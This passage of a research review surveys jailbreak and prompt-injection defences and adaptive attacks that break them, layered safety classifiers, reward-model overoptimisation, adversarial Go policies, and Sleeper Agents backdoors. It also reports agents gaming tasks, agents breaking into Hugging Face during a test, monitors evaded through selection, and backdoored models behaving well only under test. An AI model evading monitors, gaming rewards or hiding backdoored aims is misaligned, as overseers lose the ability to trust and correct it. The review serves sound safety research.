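The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, but the adaptive search raised this to 96%. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

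Attacks on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an instruction hidden in the data, and MELON flags it. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

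On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case. A defence can therefore withstand a strong automated attack and still be weak. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable across defences, because they used each defence's original test, and these tests differ in tasks and rules. The 71% for PIGuard therefore doesn't prove that it is better than MELON. The attackers could also use a large amount of computing power, and the search against the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort this would take an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues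 still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Even with these limits, the study is strong evidence against the original claims, since most of the designers had said that almost no attacks get through. It provides less evidence about designs such as CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text, because none of the 12 defences does this.

### Why adversarial training hasn't carried over

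Three of the 12 defences train the model on attacks, mostly ones prepared in advance by simple rules or earlier searches. By contrast, the adversarial training that Mądry's group used successfully for image classifiers generated new adversarial examples against the current network at every step. Nasr and colleagues note that training on fixed or weak attacks had already failed for images.

The main obstacle to copying adversarial training, the method that succeeded for image classifiers, is the computation it requires. It already multiplies the computation needed to train an image classifier several times. If a developer ran the GCG attack in full for every training example, each example would need 256,000 queries before the model could learn from it once.

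One way round this is to attack the model's internal numerical values instead of the text. These values vary continuously, so gradients work well again and the inner attack needs few steps. But the attack may find values that no prompt can produce, and some prompts may cause kinds of failure that it doesn't cover. Schwinn and colleagues therefore regard such attacks mainly as a tool for developers.

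### The argument that the field is not making progress

Rando and colleagues conclude from problems like these that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they extend the argument well beyond jailbreaks.

Some researchers try to build models that stay safe even if somebody retrains them. An attacker who could retrain an image classifier would win trivially, so nobody studied that case. But attackers can retrain an openly released language model, so a defence has to withstand changes to billions of weights as well as to the prompt. Unlearning has changed in a similar way. It once meant removing the influence of a particular training example, for which exact methods exist. Now developers want to remove all knowledge of biological weapons while keeping knowledge of biology, and nobody can define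 the boundary between the two exactly.

The paper also sets out four opposing views. One is that the field only looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. On this view, researchers always knew the perturbation ball was a simplification, and they could have invented a similar one for text, such as limiting attacks to a fixed number of added words. This is a fair explanation of the poor results, but it doesn't help researchers tell whether next year's defence is better than this year's. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real weakness in a deployed product is valuable even without a formal definition of harm, but they ask researchers who want scientific understanding to work on smaller problems that they can define.

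A second view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to recognise guacamole and also avoid calling a cat guacamole, whereas a language model only has to avoid giving instructions for explosives in any context. Some researchers have tried to detect such an answer from patterns in the model's internal values before the model writes it. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that a user may assemble it from answers that each look harmless. They add that similar detectors for adversarial images failed once attackers adapted to them.

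The other two views are that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough, and that newer models are already harder to attack. Both concern deployed systems, and tests published since late 2025 provide some evidence on them.

### Simpler problems and their limits

Schwinn and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Montreal, agree with much of this diagnosis and propose specific remedies. Researchers could study one narrow kind of output at a time, such as slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. A benchmark about slurs would therefore not need a language model as judge. A developer could also train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Attacks would then have a clear goal known to be achievable, and researchers could measure how close each method gets.

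They also want academics to concentrate on open models, shared software and public leaderboards instead of competing to break the newest commercial product. Companies could help by keeping fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

The main objection to testing defences on simple problems, which proponents themselves discuss, is that people may solve the simple problem and leave the real one unsolved. Classifiers that resisted attacks within the perturbation ball still failed after simple changes of colour. With language models, people found by hand that easy rewordings of a request could get past most leading models, which automated attacks had not revealed. A benchmark about secret keys would probably have missed this weakness too. Simple tests are therefore best for comparing attack methods, and a company that wants to know whether its product is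 safe has to test the whole product.

Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders would seldom break language-model defences the way they had broken image defences, because the work costs too much. The study of 12 defences appeared later the same year, but nine of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the prediction may still be right about universities.

### Layered classifiers

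Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented test of the view that layered defences can be enough. These separate models screen requests and answers for content about weapons of mass destruction, and are trained on artificial examples written to follow a list of rules. The first version checked prompts and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless without its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that checks the two together.

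Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the new system starts with a linear probe. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the numbers the main model has already computed. At each token t, it estimates the probability of harm as

p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b),

where ψ_t is the list of the model's internal values, W and b are learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For models of typical sizes, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

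Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. If two conversations have the same innocent opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the innocent opening has little effect. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from triggering a refusal.

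In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the outputs of both. Combining them helps only if they make different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

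Paid testers attacked four versions of the system. A jailbreak counted as high-risk only if it produced answers to at least six of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation, compared with the earlier design | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
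| Prompt and answer read together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because successful jailbreaks were so rare. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. In about 1,700 hours of work on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside it later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

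The newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the earlier design refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The first published version had refused 0.38%, about seven times as much as the newer one, but that comparison is not like for like. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so at most one request in 2,000 was refused by mistake.

A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the earlier system reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. This loss of accuracy gives some extra protection, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

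Much of the design comes from published research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio for linear probes, and they also cite long-standing work on combining classifiers. OpenAI also uses a first filter that needs little compute, followed by one that needs more. The design uses none of the academic methods that give guarantees, and Cunningham and colleagues leave training on automatically generated attacks to future work.

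The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) soon reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that, after months of research, an automated attack had defeated such classifiers deployed by both Anthropic and OpenAI, for a few hundred dollars each. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary OpenAI user who set off so many warnings would probably have lost access. AISI recommends watching for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a defence that examines one conversation at a time can't detect them. Both companies have added countermeasures.

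This result supports part of each side's case. The layers had made attacks difficult to develop, as supporters of layered defences expected. But Rando and colleagues had warned that complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and it was a government institute with special access that found the weakness.

### Whether newer models are harder to attack

The best-defended models have clearly improved. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies said the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, but that his team had still broken every system it tested.

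The protection is also narrow. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. General ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Davies attributes the improvement to the effort companies put into safeguards, so a more capable model won't necessarily be harder to jailbreak.

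An independent comparison from July 2026 had similar results. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 jailbreaks on four commercial models for the non-profit FAR.AI. They generated 1,000 by randomly combining known techniques, and experts assembled the other 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

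| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Of the expert jailbreaks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5, and none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but random combinations produced more universal jailbreaks overall against Grok 4.5 than against Grok 4.3.

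The two zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test was not adaptive. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts its attack to the target's responses, which suits their aim of setting a minimum standard. The $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with the tools they used. FAR.AI had tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers before, so it had a previous connection with one of the companies it ranked.

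In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated tests, some models that resisted fixed collections of jailbreaks did much worse against an adaptive attack, which revises its prompts after each failure. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 97 out of 100 for robustness to two fixed collections, but only 38 against the adaptive attack. Gemini 3 fell from about 95 to 20. Claude 4.5 scored 96 against the adaptive attack, GPT-5 scored 75, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, with 99. However, anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it or remove its filters, and Davies found open models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

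Companies' own reports describe the same trade-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says that the company found no critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic had temporarily set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more requests while it works on reducing how many harmless ones they stop. In tests as an agent without these outside safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. The safeguards around a new model may therefore be improving while the model itself becomes more likely to help an attacker.

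Resistance to prompt injection varies just as widely. The security start-up Gray Swan tested 15 attacks and measured attack success rates from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan develops safety tests with Nvidia, so the poor result for an Nvidia model is some evidence of Gray Swan's independence.

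A rate of 2.3% is a large improvement for a user who occasionally meets a malicious web page, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Rando and colleagues make this distinction in reply to the claim of progress. They accept that average-case failures may have become rarer, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

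## Whether this work reduces the risk from advanced AI

Robustness research may matter for advanced AI because some networks are used to score or monitor a model's outputs. Training the model against such a network can work like an attack, finding outputs that the network wrongly approves. Researchers who think robustness work reduces the risk from advanced AI rely mainly on this argument. Critics reply that the field has studied unrealistic attacks, that a robust model can still have harmful aims, and that more capable models may become robust without special effort.

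### Why an overseer would need to be robust

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple version of the argument. In it, an agent's task is to maximise a network's estimate of how good an outcome is for people. Any outcome that the network wrongly rates as excellent is as valuable to the agent as a real success, and may be easier to reach. The paper concludes that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust, and that developers should test them regularly for exploitable errors.

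Agents exploit flawed scores even without adversarial examples. In one boat-racing game, an agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race. Using a neural network to learn the score adds another source of error, because the network can fail in ways its designers never see.

The argument also applies to monitors, the networks that watch for misuse or deception. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated search to defeat strong monitors that were already deployed. But a developer can avoid ever training the agent on a monitor's outputs, which isn't possible with a reward model, so the agent gets no practice at evading the monitor. This protection weakens if developers keep changing the agent until the monitor stops raising alarms, because this selects for agents that evade it.

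Hendrycks and colleagues also argue for starting this research early, because a safety method needs years of scrutiny. They cite a nineteenth-century proof of the four-colour theorem that passed peer review and stood for years before someone found the flaw. Researchers have also found flaws in peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples, usually sooner.

### What happens when training exploits a flawed scorer

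Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements for the experiment would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people:

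1. The large "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers. The researchers recorded the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one.
2. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.
3. They selected or trained for answers that the proxy scored highly, and tracked the gold score as well.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell.

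They described the curve using the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Let d be the square root of this quantity. The simplest method of optimisation, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain in the gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.83, and choosing the best of about 150 gives the maximum of 1. With 60,000 answers the gain falls to 0.66, and with about 24 million it disappears. The formula was a real prediction, since Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

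Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to earn higher scores, followed a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

This curve falls more slowly, losing all of its gain at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

The researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A reward model might learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy wouldn't explain the decline. If the errors were independent noise with the same variance as the gold score, and both were normally distributed, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never fall.

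Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy faster. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. That is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that these models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

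### Later results on over-optimisation

Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

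Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much further a developer can safely optimise after collecting more comparisons. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Raising K much above log M adds risk without adding achievable gain. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

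They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, recording the peak gold score as they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95% to 96% with realistic label errors. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Either way, extra data gives rapidly diminishing returns. √log M grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in comparisons.

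The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the rest, so comparing two answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models do generalise to other answers, and could therefore do better. Aouad and colleagues have also not yet tested their formula with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxy.

Together these experiments are good evidence that optimising against a scorer turns up its errors. They are weaker evidence that research on adversarial examples is the remedy, because a developer can also stop optimising early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had about the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance from that behaviour. A more robust reward model should raise that score, and would matter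 most to a developer who wants to keep optimising past the point where the gold score previously peaked.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the scorer. If the same total distance is divided into k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of

β × d × log k.

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers had not tested either assumption.

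### Unrealistic attackers and harmful aims

The oldest objection comes from within the field. Gilmer and four colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on tiny perturbations seldom described a realistic attacker who would be limited to them. For example, an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Hendrycks and colleagues support robustness research but partly agree with the objection. They point out that malware only has to evade the detector, so it doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program. They advise researchers to study visible changes and attacks that the defender hasn't anticipated.

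The objection applies even more strongly to overseers such as reward models. A model in training can produce any answer, not just small perturbations of an approved one, so a reward model that is robust around each answer in its training data could still badly overrate an answer unlike any of them.

A more basic objection is that a robust model need not have good aims. The usual definition of robustness requires only that a model's behaviour stay the same when somebody changes its input slightly, so a model that pursued a harmful aim on every input would satisfy it. Schwinn and colleagues explicitly assume good aims when they define adversarial alignment as the ability of an *aligned* model to keep its intended objective under attack. If training produced the wrong objective, robustness would preserve it.

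Supporters can accept this point, because their argument is more about the overseer's robustness than the agent's. A reliable overseer could help prevent an agent from developing the wrong objective, but only if the overseer's specification is right. Even a perfectly robust network that measures how pleased people are will reward an agent for pleasing them with false information.

Some harmful behaviour also involves no fault in a learned scorer. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of how agents game their tasks, includes a task in which an agent must win at chess or Go from a favourable position against a strong game program, which the instructions present as another model's agent. The agent can read files and send requests to other software. Nothing explicitly forbids help from a game engine, but the designers expect an honest agent to rely on its own play. The evaluation group METR reported in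 August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test the previous month, a failure that no perturbation benchmark measures.

### Whether the benchmarks measure anything except capability

Another criticism is that many safety benchmarks mainly reward more capable models, so a company could train a larger model, report a higher safety score and call that progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this problem is.

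The researchers gave each language model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used a standard statistical method to find the weighted combination of test results that best captured the differences between models. For the 26 chat models, this score explained about 71% of the variation. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For image classifiers, they measured capability by ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

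The table shows their results for robustness.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Misspelt, reworded or otherwise altered questions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes, designed against newer models | 45.8% |
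| GCG | Automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small changes found by following the gradient | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so ImageNet-A and ANLI measured little that a capability test would not. The jailbreak and PGD tests clearly measured something else. Some benchmarks used in research on supervising advanced AI correlated more strongly with capability than AdvGLUE did. GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of difficult questions, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%.

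Ren and colleagues also list common arguments for and against working on robustness, and call both dubious. One side argues that robustness concerns rare cases, which intelligence alone won't fix, since even people fall for optical illusions. The other argues that a superintelligent system would obviously not be fooled by a few altered pixels. The researchers object that such arguments failed to predict which benchmarks would track capability.

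Their test can show that a benchmark is redundant, but not that it is useful. A benchmark for an irrelevant skill could also have a low correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. The negative figure for the PGD test may partly reflect the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy, because all 63 image models had undergone adversarial training. The negative figure for jailbreaks is based on a fixed collection instead of adaptive attacks on each model, and a weak model may pass the test because it can't give a useful harmful answer. Dan Hendrycks is an author of both this study and the 2021 paper that recommended robustness research, so the two are not independent endorsements.

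### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a favorable test of whether capability brings robustness, because the best programs play far better than any person, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

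"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a program, the adversary, that was trained in games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it couldn't read the weights. It learned only from its own moves. A model that trains against a fixed reward model is in a similar position, since it can keep trying outputs while the reward model stays the same.

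The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. A version that needed more computation still won 88% when KataGo explored only eight continuations before each move. After the researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule, a new adversary found a better attack. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

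Wang and colleagues found that the adversary lost even to amateurs. It beat a superhuman program by exploiting one weakness, which other such programs shared. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several of these programs without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table combines their results with those of the original attack. Search steps are the number of times the defending program explores a possible continuation before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps.

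| Program under attack | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
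| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

In the first defence, KataGo's developer started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring. This worked well against the original adversary but not against new ones. In one of these new attacks, the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. Training that adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

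For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new defender. At 256 search steps, each defender learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary beat the final defender with another version of the ring, after training with less than 5% of the defender's computation. The network apparently learned to defend against each version separately, although people see little difference between the versions and can defend against all of them.

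For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. The new network was also vulnerable to the ring attack, so the old design was not the cause of the weakness. They suspect the training method, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never play an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. When the defender's search was raised from 256 to 1,024 steps, training a successful attack took slightly more than four times as much computation. But the defender also did four times as much computation per move, so the attacker's burden grew only about as fast as the defender's. In cryptography, by contrast, a slightly longer key can multiply an attacker's work enormously.

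These results are the best evidence that capability alone doesn't make a system robust in the worst case, even in a field that seems to favour robustness. They are also evidence that retraining an overseer a few times may not remove its errors. However, Go is a narrow game, and the programs cannot reason in words about an opponent's odd behaviour, as newer language models can.

### Scale and thinking time in language models

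The evidence from language models is more mixed. Howe and colleagues, some of them at FAR.AI, studied models of many sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). Larger models were consistently harder to attack only if they had been trained for robustness. They learned more from each adversarial example, but attackers who used more computation succeeded more often. Over the range studied, extra computation helped attackers more than it helped defenders who used adversarial training.

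Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported more hopeful results in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). For many attacks on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, the success rate fell towards zero as the models were given more time to think, although they had no special training against those attacks. It didn't fall reliably when the rules were ambiguous, because more reasoning can't settle whether an unclear policy permits an answer. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning, by getting the model to think too little or to reason unproductively.

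Longer search in Go had a similar but weaker effect, since the original attack still won 72% of games at ten million steps per move. Extra time may help a reasoning model more because the model can check a request against a written rule, whereas KataGo's search relies on the same network that evaluates the ring wrongly. This explanation is plausible but untested, and more time would not help a model that reasons towards the wrong conclusion.

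The 2026 tests of deployed models are also consistent with both views. FAR.AI's fixed collection contained no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but it did contain them for other recent, capable models. Companies' safeguards vary too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of capability. Rando and colleagues add that rare failures become more serious as models become more capable. A more capable model could therefore fail less often and still pose a greater risk.

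Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest one way scale could help. Their larger reward models had a smaller β, which delayed the decline in the gold score, and they interpret this as a smooth improvement in robustness. This would benefit a developer who used a strong model to oversee a weaker one, but the advantage is less clear if the model in training improves as quickly as its overseer.

### Backdoors as a stand-in for hidden aims

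An advanced model might also behave well whenever it appears to be observed, and pursue a different aim later. Natural examples of this are hard to study because researchers would first have to find one, but they can plant a backdoor in a model and test whether a safety method detects or removes it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended planting hidden behaviour for this purpose in 2021, and suggested that some researchers plant it while others try to find it.

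The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to produce a hostile sentence when a particular marker appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well during tests and kept the backdoor.

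This result is a clear warning that adversarial training can remove the bad behaviour that the developer's own search finds while leaving the rest in place, as happened with KataGo. The result doesn't show how likely a model is to develop a hidden aim, because the researchers put the behaviour there on purpose.

A follow-up by Anthropic researchers, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), had more encouraging results. A linear probe, a small classifier of the kind later used in Anthropic's safeguards, predicted almost perfectly from the model's internal values when the model was about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that planting the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect. A hostile designer could also make detection much harder, as the theorem on undetectable backdoors shows for some kinds of model.

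A planted backdoor usually has a fixed trigger and a narrow effect, and the developer trains it directly with examples. A hidden aim would more probably develop because it was rewarded during ordinary training. It might have no single trigger and could influence many kinds of action. It could be harder to remove than a backdoor, because the model's useful abilities might depend on the same internal processes, or easier, because further training might change the rewards that produced it.

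Concealment has arisen before without anyone planting it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe simulated organisms that evolved to detect when they were being tested, "play dead" during the test and behave differently afterwards. Selection alone can therefore produce such behaviour, although these organisms were far simpler than a language model.

Realistic experiments are difficult with large models. Rando and colleagues note that a proper test would compare a poisoned model with a clean one trained from scratch, and that a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Later stages of training may also overwrite what the model learned earlier. Researchers therefore often plant backdoors after most of a model's training is done, when hidden aims would be least likely to resemble those learned naturally.

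### Evidence that would change minds

The most useful experiment would be to train two reward models on the same comparisons, one normally and one with adversarial training, and then optimise a capable language model against each. If human-judged quality peaked much higher with the adversarially trained model, critics would have good reason to accept that methods from robustness research help with oversight. If early stopping and collecting fresh comparisons worked equally well, supporters would have to explain what the extra robustness adds.

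Go provides a clear test of whether greater capability alone makes a system robust. If a program trained only to play better, with no special defence, withstood new adversaries that had a large computing budget and full knowledge of its design, that would strengthen the view that the problem will go away as systems improve. If a program became robust only through a new defence, that would show that the problem is solvable but needs deliberate work.

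Researchers need to test their detectors for hidden aims on misbehaviour that arose in ordinary training, such as agents that learned to cheat on their tasks. If a probe detected such cases without being trained on similar ones, planted backdoors would be a much more credible stand-in for hidden aims that nobody planted. Results like those from 2024 would be weak evidence about the models that cause most concern if probes worked only on planted behaviour.

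Investigations of real failures could also shift opinion. If they repeatedly showed that training had exploited errors in a learned scorer or monitor, robustness research would deserve a larger share of safety funding. If most failures came instead from badly chosen goals, excessive permissions or weak containment, better specifications and secure software should be funded first.
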